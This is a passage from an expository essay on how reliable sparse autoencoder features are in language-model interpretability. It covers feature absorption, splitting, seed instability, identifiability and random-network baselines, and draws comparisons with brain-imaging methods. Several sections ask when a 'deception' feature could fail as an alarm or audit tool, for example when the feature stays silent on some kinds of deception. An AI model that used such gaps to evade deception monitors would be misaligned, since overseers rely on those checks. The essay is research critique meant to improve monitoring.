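*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes the resulting features as gerrymandered. For example, a feature might be active on 95 percent of the words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5 percent. A labeling model cannot detect this gap if it is given only the strongest examples. This is a problem for anyone using a "deception" feature as an alarm, because the dictionary may also contain a feature for one particular kind of deception, and the general feature could be inactive in just those cases. Training on more of the usual text would not help, because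 the gap is part of the best solution to the SAE's training objective.

### Changing the objective

If the objective causes the trouble, researchers can change it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE that contains five nested dictionaries. The smallest consists of the first 2,048 features and the largest of all 65,536. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own features, and the loss adds up the five errors.

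Suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if its S feature is active and 2 if it isn't, so training favors keeping the feature active. In Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model, with an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 with nested dictionaries and 0.49 with a standard SAE. The nested dictionaries explained 70 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 72 percent for the standard SAE, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

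Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption results from a short-sighted objective rather than a basic limit of the method. This supports the method's defenders, since Gall's procedure had no loss that anyone could inspect and correct. But the researchers knew that the new boundaries between features were better because they knew how words are spelled, and nobody has an equally reliable standard for judging features that represent deception.

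The repair is also incomplete. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs are still susceptible to a soft form of absorption, which testing whether a feature is on or off doesn't detect. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same high-value features at different sparsity levels. The sparsity setting also affects which features become active within a single dictionary. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates that, assuming the smallest dictionary has learned the general direction, a specific feature becomes active only if the squared strength of its part of the activation exceeds the sparsity penalty for one more active feature.

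Other borders come from details that look technical. In dictionaries for Gemma 2, researchers found features that were active on 10 to 50 percent of inputs and came in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when they used a version of the SAE that allows negative numbers in its code. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives why this happens. If the code can't go below zero and the penalty is small, the optimal way to store a quantity that is active more than half the time is to give each of its two sides a feature. Anyone who labeled such a pair as two concepts would be labeling a consequence of the function $f$. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) makes the more general point that the form of the encoder limits where in activation space a feature can be active, so each design suits some arrangements of concepts and handles others badly.

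The training texts also affect which features a dictionary learns. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. He checked 3,700 features of a GPT-2 dictionary and found no pair that broke this rule on the web text used to train the dictionary or on English Wikipedia. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature from these pairs is correctly described as standing for islands and beaches in web text, and as active on nested indentation in code.

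### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for stretches that encode ordinary text. Splitting seems harmless if larger dictionaries only show the same things in more detail, as a stronger microscope would. A large enough dictionary might then reach the basic units.

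Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and two dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

To test whether smaller dictionaries are complete, researchers moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A better reconstruction means the feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a worse one means the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by how closely their directions matched any in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among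 the 768 in the smallest, including one that is active on the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore leave things out, but comparing a larger dictionary to a stronger microscope is only half right, because some of its features repeat information the smaller one already had.

The remaining features mostly repeat what the smaller dictionary had, but with fewer active at a time. Some resemble several of the smaller dictionary's features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. Representing three colors and three shapes separately takes six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square activates only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, the penalty drops from 2 to 1.41, as with "short". Neither concept implies the other here, so absorption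 is a special case of a wider tendency to give combinations their own features.

They then trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to test whether these could be decomposed into simpler parts. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size.

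This is good evidence that many features of large dictionaries are combinations, but weaker evidence that they are *only* combinations, because the parts accounted for just 55 percent of the variation in the directions. The rest of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. The second SAE also has its own size and sparsity penalty, so there is no more reason to consider its parts basic than the features they came from. Leask and colleagues say they have not found canonical units and don't know whether any exist. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

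The theory gives little reason to expect splitting to stop on its own. Whenever an input activates two features, using a single feature that points straight at that input would lower the training loss. Dorrell shows that, with unlimited room, one feature per data point is an optimal solution, though inputs that lie in the same direction can share one. Such a dictionary would not count as an analysis of the network. In practice, splitting stops because the dictionary has a limited size, which researchers choose. However, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues found that many features of small dictionaries recur in all the larger ones. Both results can hold if some borders between features are much more stable than others, so it would be useful to know how stable a feature's borders are before naming it.

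### The strong feature hypothesis

Some safety plans would list everything a model represents and check each item for danger, which requires more than a set of useful features. Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, examined the view behind such plans in his 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent everything they compute with this way, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand in isolation. Smith suspects that few of his colleagues would defend this if asked, but that many of their methods assume it.

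One of Smith's objections is that nobody knows what a simple concept is. "Dog" could be simple, or it could equally be a compound of all the breeds. A dictionary can keep subdividing concepts, and a longer catalog is not necessarily a better explanation. Smith recalls a character in a Borges story who gives every number its own name and can't see that this destroys the number system.

He also points out that programs contain variables that stand for nothing outside the program, such as a counter for how many times a step has run. A network may have a direction for such a variable. Researchers who collect the texts on which it is active will either find no pattern or, worse, find a misleading one.

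His most far-reaching objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. If the chess program AlphaZero chooses a move because a long search through possible continuations favored it, the reason is spread over the whole search, and no variable holds it. A model might pursue a goal tacitly in the same way, with no "goal" feature to find.

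AlphaZero's search runs outside its network, so the chess example is a weaker challenge to the feature hypothesis than it seems. Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and offers the example to prove that tacit knowledge is possible. A commenter on the essay replied that such claims can't be assessed without a sharper definition of "feature". Smith answered that he meant a direction with a specific function in the model, so the hypothesis implies that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into such directions.

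The days of the week in GPT-2 are already an awkward case for that definition, because their features together trace out a circle, which doesn't fit on one direction. Defenders can allow a group of features to represent one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how an SAE can capture a curved shape with a fixed group of directions that together span it. The dictionary can then still represent the concept, but a label on any one feature in the group describes only part of it.

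How much this matters depends on what the features are used for. One good feature is enough to show that a model represents something worrying, and Smith does not dispute this. Only the claim that a catalog of features is complete requires the strong hypothesis.

### Structure in the data or in the model

Even a perfect description of a model's activations might not describe the features the model uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which capture statistical patterns in a layer's output, from "features of the model", which the model's later computations use.

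In one of its examples, a layer of ten neurons computes an approximation to $x^2$. The next layer's weights take a single weighted sum of the ten activations, and the rest of the network receives only that sum. But as $x$ varies, the activations trace a path through ten-dimensional space, and an SAE trained on them will describe that path. Its features could easily look meaningful, for instance by being active for a certain range of $x$, but probably none of them would be $x^2$. The next layer's weights determine the right direction, and the SAE isn't trained on those weights.

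One thought experiment from the online debate about SAEs involves a model that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty settings, such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever the settings describe. An SAE trained on the second half, with requests for hundreds of species, might well find a "giraffe" feature. Yet the second half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe, and it would draw a unicorn just as readily given suitable settings. The SAE would find the feature because the requests included giraffes.

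Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that the animal model in the second example does one thing all the time and uses all fifty settings, so nothing in it is sparse. A language model does a vast number of different things but only a few at once, and an SAE that has to cover all of them can't devote a thousand features to animals. Predicting text also rewards a model for learning the regularities of text, so the structure of the data and that of the model should overlap a good deal. Even a description at a different level from the model's own can be useful. In the discussion of the post, someone defending it agrees that the argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

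Researchers can test how far the two kinds of structure overlap on tasks where they already know what the model computes. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier work had shown that the model relies on the two names and their order, so Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand. Its direction for "Mary is the answer", for example, is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the answer minus the average over all sentences. They then compared SAEs with this standard.

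Some SAEs trained on sentences from the task worked about as well as the handmade dictionary for editing the model's internal representation of the names and their order. SAEs trained on general text also contained interpretable features for the task. However, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs tended to split what looks like one concept into many features. A dictionary can thus come close to the model's own variables, at least when its training text is as narrow as the task. The test still relies on human judgment, because it needs a task that someone has already analyzed, and the choice of attributes for the handmade dictionary turned out to be crucial.

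Another option is to include the model's computation in the training objective. Transcoders do this for one component. Other methods train the dictionary on how it affects the model's final output, or try to decompose the weights directly. It would be more accurate to describe features from these methods as "found by function".

### Brain maps that come from clustering

Many of the brain regions that neuroscientists use today were defined by an algorithm, although the contrast with anatomy assumes that their borders exist independently of any method. In 2011 Thomas Yeo and colleagues published one of the most popular maps of the human cortex, based on brain scans of 1,000 people at rest. For each point on the cortex, they computed how closely its activity followed activity at many other places. They then used a clustering algorithm to group points with similar profiles into a fixed number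 of networks.

The number of networks corresponds to the dictionary size, the similarity measure to the loss, and the resting scans to the training text. Yeo and colleagues published two maps, one with seven networks and one with 17, because both numbers gave stable results. The 17-network map divides networks of the seven-network map, much as a larger dictionary splits features. For instance, the network for movement and touch splits in two. It would be odd to ask which map contains the real networks, and neuroscientists mostly pick the one that suits their study.

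Points on the cortex exist before the clustering, just as directions in activation space exist before the SAE and can be specified by their coordinates. But the cortical points narrow the choice of networks much more than the directions narrow the choice of features. Yeo's program assigned each point to exactly one network, on a surface where neighbors tend to belong together. A space with thousands of dimensions has vastly more directions than any dictionary could hold, and they overlap, with nothing to indicate which ones are worth including.

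Some evidence for brain regions comes from anatomy rather than from a clustering program. Korbinian Brodmann based his 1909 map of the cortex on the size and layering of cells under a microscope, without measuring any activity. Anatomists can also trace which regions send fibers to which. Because a region keeps its position, researchers can examine the same spot during surgery, in a scanner and under a microscope. In the primary visual cortex, a pale stripe in the tissue, the incoming fibers that carry signals from the eyes and an orderly map of the visual field all end at about the same border. In much of the frontal and parietal lobes, the different kinds of evidence agree less well, and experts still dispute how many areas there are. Regions and features therefore differ in degree, and they differ most where the anatomy is clearest.

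Neural networks also have an anatomy, made up of neurons, attention heads and weights, but dictionary features don't follow its boundaries. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in a modern language model have one main function, researchers could return to studying neurons, which have fixed positions. The boundaries between units, at least, would then no longer depend on a sparsity penalty.

A feature would most resemble the visual cortex if several criteria that could disagree about its boundaries agreed. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare features from two dictionaries by their directions, the inputs on which they are active and their effects on the output. They prove that direction and activity can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries are exact. Two features can share a direction but never be active together,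 for example if one dictionary uses it for French contracts and the other for French novels. It is also possible for features that are always active together to have unrelated directions. If features from separately trained dictionaries match on all three criteria, their boundaries depend less on any one way of drawing them.

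## Whether dictionary features reappear across training runs and beat random baselines

Researchers can test a dictionary feature in two ways, although it has no anatomical border that could confirm it. They can train the dictionary again and see whether the feature comes back. If it never does, it may be an accident of one training run. They can also apply the same method to something that contains no learned concepts, such as an untrained network. If the method finds as much there as in a trained network, its findings are weak evidence about what the trained network has learned.

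### Matching the features of two dictionaries

The training of an SAE starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Two runs that differ only in their seed will store their features in different orders even if they learn exactly the same ones, so feature 812 of one dictionary has no connection with feature 812 of the other. Researchers therefore pair features by the cosine similarity of their directions. For two directions $a$ and $b$ of length one, this is

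$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_j a_j b_j$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The usual threshold for counting two features as the same is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so chance almost never produces 0.7, although the same angle would be a poor match in two dimensions.

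Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder row and decoder column both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42 percent of the features met this standard. For dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did.

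They call the remaining features orphans. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Many orphans still had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this label could predict fairly accurately which texts would activate the feature. The feature it was matched with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it, so the two were unrelated. An interpretable feature found in one run can therefore be missing from the next, and any single run probably misses many.

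Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The effect of size counts against the idea that dictionaries will converge on the true list of features as they grow. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete and universal list of what the model uses.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

A second run shows only whether a feature reappears once. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the seed. For each feature in one reference dictionary, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. This fraction estimates the feature's chance of reappearing in a new run.

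The average chance was about 0.75, which is also the average share of features that one dictionary has in common with another. It can therefore be compared with the 42 and 30 percent above, and it is much higher, but the model was different and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match. The method of pairing hardly matters, since a one-to-one pairing produced nearly the same set of matched features.

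Few features reappear at close to the average rate, though. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its chance of reappearing in another run is at least 95 percent and unstable if it is at most 5 percent. About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

Stable features also contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next word. The researchers deleted random sets of stable or unstable features from the code and passed the resulting reconstruction to the rest of GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable features because those are active less often (on 0.18 percent of positions, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones). Even so, deleting unstable features worsened the reconstruction and the predictions only slightly, while deleting stable ones worsened both much more.

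Typical unstable features had labels such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while typical stable ones had labels such as "the phrase 'so as to'". The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of unstable features' labels and 11 percent of stable features' labels. For "phrase", the figures were 4 and 32 percent. Given only the labels of 100 features, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of them as stable or unstable. A user with only one dictionary could therefore be a little more suspicious of labels about spelling.

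As the researchers increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then leveled off at about 8 percent. Changing the type of SAE made a bigger difference. An ordinary SAE with a sparsity penalty had only 0.3 percent unstable features, but it explained 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for a Top-k SAE with about as many active features. Another option is to pool the features of several runs, keep those that recur most often and briefly train the resulting dictionary. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations about as well.

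A feature can reappear across training runs and still be wrong. For example, a "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short" is part of the best solution to the training objective, so every run should tend toward it. Repeating the training would not expose this error, just as adding patients does not correct the error in stroke maps.

### Unstable features in a stable space

When a feature doesn't reappear in a new training run, the new dictionary may have missed something, or it may represent the same thing with different features. The second case could arise with the days of the week, which GPT-2 arranges in a circle. Suppose one dictionary covers the plane of the circle with three features, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point in the plane is then a weighted sum of at most two of them, with no negative weights. A second dictionary could do the same with features at 60,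 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature would be 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as having reappeared, even though both dictionaries can represent every point in the plane exactly.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from different runs occupied approximately the same space, although their individual directions differed. They also built artificial data with 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

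This shows that the mechanism is enough to produce unstable features, but the researchers don't claim that it produces all of them. The unstable features of GPT-2 take up the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while the same number of stable features takes up about 620. The smaller space is still very large, and nobody has yet broken it down into planes or other simple pieces that would explain individual features. Where the explanation holds, a label should describe the whole group of features, because the way the group divides into individual features varies from run to run.

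If many features crowd into one region, a feature might also count as stable just because a neighbor of its true counterpart happens to be close enough to pass the threshold. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on the small model Pythia-70M by comparing when matched features are active. The typical correlation was 0.90 between a stable feature and its match, and at most 0.03 between the feature and its second-best match. They also rotated one of the dictionaries at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the others, and no feature then had a match above 0.7. Stable features therefore agree across runs in both direction and activity, although these two criteria can disagree in principle.

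The share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. In the same experiments, 64 percent were stable when the SAE kept 64 active features per position, but only 3 percent were when it kept 256. Most features in the second case were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16 percent were stable. In all three studies, the runs used the same text in the same order, so the figures isolate the effect of the seed. Runs on different text would probably agree less.

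### When there is only one possible dictionary

A method is *identifiable* if the data determine its result, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the features. Mathematicians were studying identifiability for sparse sums long before SAEs, and one of their conditions uses the spark of a dictionary. The spark is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others.

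If every code has at most $m$ active features and the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation can have two different codes. If two different codes rebuilt the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2m$ directions that equals zero. One of these directions would then be a weighted sum of the others, which a spark above $2m$ rules out.

The two-neuron example from the first section fails this condition. Its three directions lie in a plane, where any third direction is a weighted sum of the first two, so the spark is 3. With two active features, the condition requires a spark greater than 4. The same activations could therefore represent either a French contract or a legal text with recipes in it.

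A unique code for a known dictionary doesn't mean that training will find that dictionary, which is a harder problem. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Song and colleagues that if a Top-k SAE reconstructs its data with zero error, then its dictionary meets the spark condition and its features are unique except for their order and scale. Real SAEs don't come close to zero error. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues leave about 11 percent of the variation unexplained. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also intractable, so in practice nobody can check the condition directly.

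Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) extend this theory in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that agreement on the dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. The French contract illustrates this, since both readings use the same three directions. Anyone who relies on a feature as an alarm therefore needs the codes to be stable as well as the dictionary.

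They also replace the spark with a measurable condition. For combinations of features that occur together, the reconstruction must have nearly the same length as the code, which is true if the features' directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Two runs must then arrive at nearly the same dictionary and codes, provided that the reconstruction error is small and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

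To get closer to these conditions, Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a Top-k SAE. They allowed negative numbers in the code, added a penalty for directions that overlap too much, and had the encoder compute the code in several steps instead of one. The table shows how closely pairs of runs matched. "Directions" is the average cosine between matched features, and "active features" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

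| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active features | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| with negative numbers | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| with all three changes | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full method nearly eliminates the differences between runs on artificial data. On a language model, it is no more consistent across runs than the SAE it was meant to improve, although its reconstructions are more accurate. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that a language model's activations are not the sparse sums that the theory assumes, in which case there is no single correct dictionary to find. The simplest change, allowing negative numbers, helped in both settings.

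Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the ambiguity by training the features in a strict order of importance, which extends the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs. This method also worked much better on artificial data than on a real model. In Gemma 2, the most important features became more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the average stability of all features was lower.

### Why correcting for many tests is not enough

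A standard analysis falsely identified emotional regions in a dead salmon's brain, and that study is the model for testing a method where there is nothing to find. The simple fix was to raise the threshold with the number of tests, because someone who tests 16,384 places at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand should expect about 16 false alarms. Someone who searches a dictionary for a "deception" feature faces the same problem and can use the same fix.

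Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper problem, which this correction does not fix. Collecting more data gets rid of false alarms that arise from luck, but it cannot show which of several explanations is right if they all fit a network's activations equally well. For example, no amount of text and no significance threshold would favor one of the three-feature dictionaries for the days of the week over the other. Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability and think it underlies many of the field's unreliable results.

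A small demonstration used BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. A probe trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from movie reviews could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is probably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "wonderful" is good evidence of a positive review. The result shows that the activations contain this information, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned about sentiment.

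Their remedy is to treat a randomized network as the null hypothesis, the case where there is nothing to discover. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on many copies with random weights, and accepts a finding only if it is stronger in the trained network. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues nonetheless call it a very low bar. A finding that passes reflects something about the training but could still be one of several explanations that fit equally well.

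### Labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained version of each model and several random ones. One random version was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then had a language model label the features and measured how well each label predicted where its feature was active.

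In many settings, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest model but narrow in the largest. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave the network a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, which removed even the information about which word it was.

Part of the explanation may be simple algebra. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x=\sum_i z_i d_i$, as it might be if each direction stood for a word or a property of a word. If the layer multiplies this by a table of random weights $W$, the result is

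$$Wx=\sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)$$

which is a sum with the same code and new directions. The sparse structure of language survives, and an SAE can find it again although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks make their input sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

Features in the trained and random models did differ in the variety of words that activate them. In the trained models, this variety grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, features tended to remain tied to one word or a few. So the labels for a random network's features can be accurate, but they mostly describe specific words.

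Earlier results also suggest that the finding doesn't hold for every model. Label scores did separate the trained network from a random one in the small one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Another group found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two kinds of test by training dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights and checking both labels and stability. Many features again had high-scoring labels, but the share of stable features fell sharply from its high level in the trained model. Repeating the dictionary training can therefore reveal a failure that can't be seen from label scores, at least in this one model.

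### Dictionaries with known or random parts

The most direct way to test an SAE is to check whether it recovers features that are already known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct number of features, both in total and active at a time.

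In the easier version, every direction was equally common. The Top-k SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variation. BatchTopK, for example, had features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs now explained about 71 percent of the variation, but Top-k recovered only 43 percent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. This matters for safety work, where the concepts of greatest interest may be rare.

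The hidden directions could in principle be determined, because random directions in 100 dimensions almost always have a spark of 101, far above the 40 that 20 active features require. But an SAE can stop well short of zero error, where the theory gives no guarantee. The result also suggests that stability doesn't imply correctness. JumpReLU dictionaries had fewer unstable features than Top-k ones on GPT-2, yet recovered far fewer of the true directions on these data. This is only tentative evidence because the comparison spans two quite different settings, and Korznikov and colleagues found that Top-k lost its advantage on real activations.

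Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the baselines there were partly random dictionaries. In the first version, the decoder directions were fixed at random values and only the rest of the SAE was trained. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which texts activated a feature. All three were compared with normal SAEs on layer 12 of a Gemma 2 model.

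| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: how well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: how well the single best feature detects a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. A trained mechanism picks which features to change, so the edit has some of the freedom that let Wang and Veitch make successful edits at random attention heads. The probing test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and in a set that large, even some random directions will carry information about the concept.

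These scores come from different baselines, which makes the baselines look stronger than they are. The 0.69 comes from the baseline with fixed directions, and the 0.73 from the one whose directions could move a little. The fixed-direction baseline scored only about 0.55 on editing. Every baseline had worse reconstruction than the trained SAEs in every comparison. Across two models, the trained SAEs were also significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing.

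The directions that could move are also less random than they seem. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any concept at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is a strong match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of lining up with a true feature. This is correct if lining up means a cosine of 0.8, but a partial match may be enough to pass the tests. They partly addressed this problem by raising the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, which leaves a cosine of at most about 0.31 for the concept. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. So dictionaries whose directions are mostly random can still score well on these tests, even if the headline comparison exaggerates how random they are.

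### What a tie with a random baseline means

These results don't show that dictionary features are meaningless. When a score fails to separate trained from random, it is no longer useful as evidence, and the question it was meant to settle is open again. A word count, for example, can't distinguish a novel from the same words in random order, but that doesn't mean the novel has no plot. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture only what is in a random network. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

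In the experiments on known features, by contrast, the SAEs did miss most of the features. But these experiments used artificial features that occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in language. When the researchers used a benchmark with more realistic correlations, Top-k SAEs again came closest to the true features, and the other SAEs again recovered them poorly despite good reconstructions.

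Neuroscientists cannot run any of these controls on a human brain. They cannot grow the same brain twice from different starting points, scramble its connections while leaving the rest intact, or build one with 3,200 known functions and count how many a scanner finds. Instead, they have tested their methods on a fish, computer chips and simulated lesions. Interpretability researchers can run the controls on the networks they study, and for small models this takes little compute. Each of Korznikov's SAEs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

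A collection as large as Gemma Scope is not easy to retrain. Comparing the dictionaries already in it does not replace retraining with a different seed, because they all started from the same seed, as Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose.

Lim and colleagues offer an estimate that takes less compute. They predicted whether a feature would be stable from six statistics of a single run, with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How often a feature is active scored only 0.61 alone. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's ten nearest neighbors crowd around it. Contrary to what they had expected, isolated features tended to disappear. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.82 on a model about six times as large. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77, but only after they rescaled the statistics to suit that model; without rescaling, it did worse than chance. Someone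 who publishes a dictionary could use such a predictor to mark the features that are unlikely to reappear in another run, before anyone names them.

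## What a feature's label claims and when it can be trusted

Suppose that a feature has reappeared in every training run, that no random network contains anything like it, and that someone has given it the label "deception". People who rely on this label may be assuming as many as four things:

1. The feature is active on texts that involve deception.
2. It is active only on such texts.
3. The model uses it for deception, whether to recognize lies or to tell them.
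4. Deception is a real division of what the model does, rather than one English word for several unrelated operations.

How many of these claims have to be true depends on how the label is used. An alarm triggered by the feature is useless if honest text keeps setting it off. Deleting the feature makes the model more honest only if the model uses it to deceive. An auditor who clears a model because the feature stayed inactive assumes that all deception goes through that feature, which is unlikely if "deception" covers several operations. The usual evidence for a label is a page of passages that strongly activate the feature, which shows little more than that the feature responds to some deception.

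### Reverse inference in brain imaging

In 2011, a newspaper article claimed that people literally love their iPhones. Its author had scanned 16 people while they heard or watched a ringing phone, and had seen activity in the insula, a part of the cortex that he associated with love and compassion. The psychologist Russell Poldrack, who retells the case in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, responded with a letter signed by 44 other neuroscientists. He wrote that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making its activity is associated with negative emotions more often than with positive ones.

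Five years earlier, Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, had worked out how much this kind of reverse inference is worth. It isn't logically valid, because an area that is active during one mental process may also be active during others. But it can still be evidence. If $X$ is the process and $Z$ is activity in the area, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the process was at work:

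$$P(X\mid Z)=\frac{P(Z\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z\mid X)\,P(X)+P(Z\mid \text{not }X)\,P(\text{not }X)}$$

$P(X)$, the prior, is how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan. The inference otherwise depends on the area's selectivity, which is how much more often the area is active when the process is occurring than when it is not.

Poldrack did the calculation for Broca's area and language using the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted how many of the comparisons reported activity inside a cube 20 millimeters wide in the left frontal lobe.

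| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

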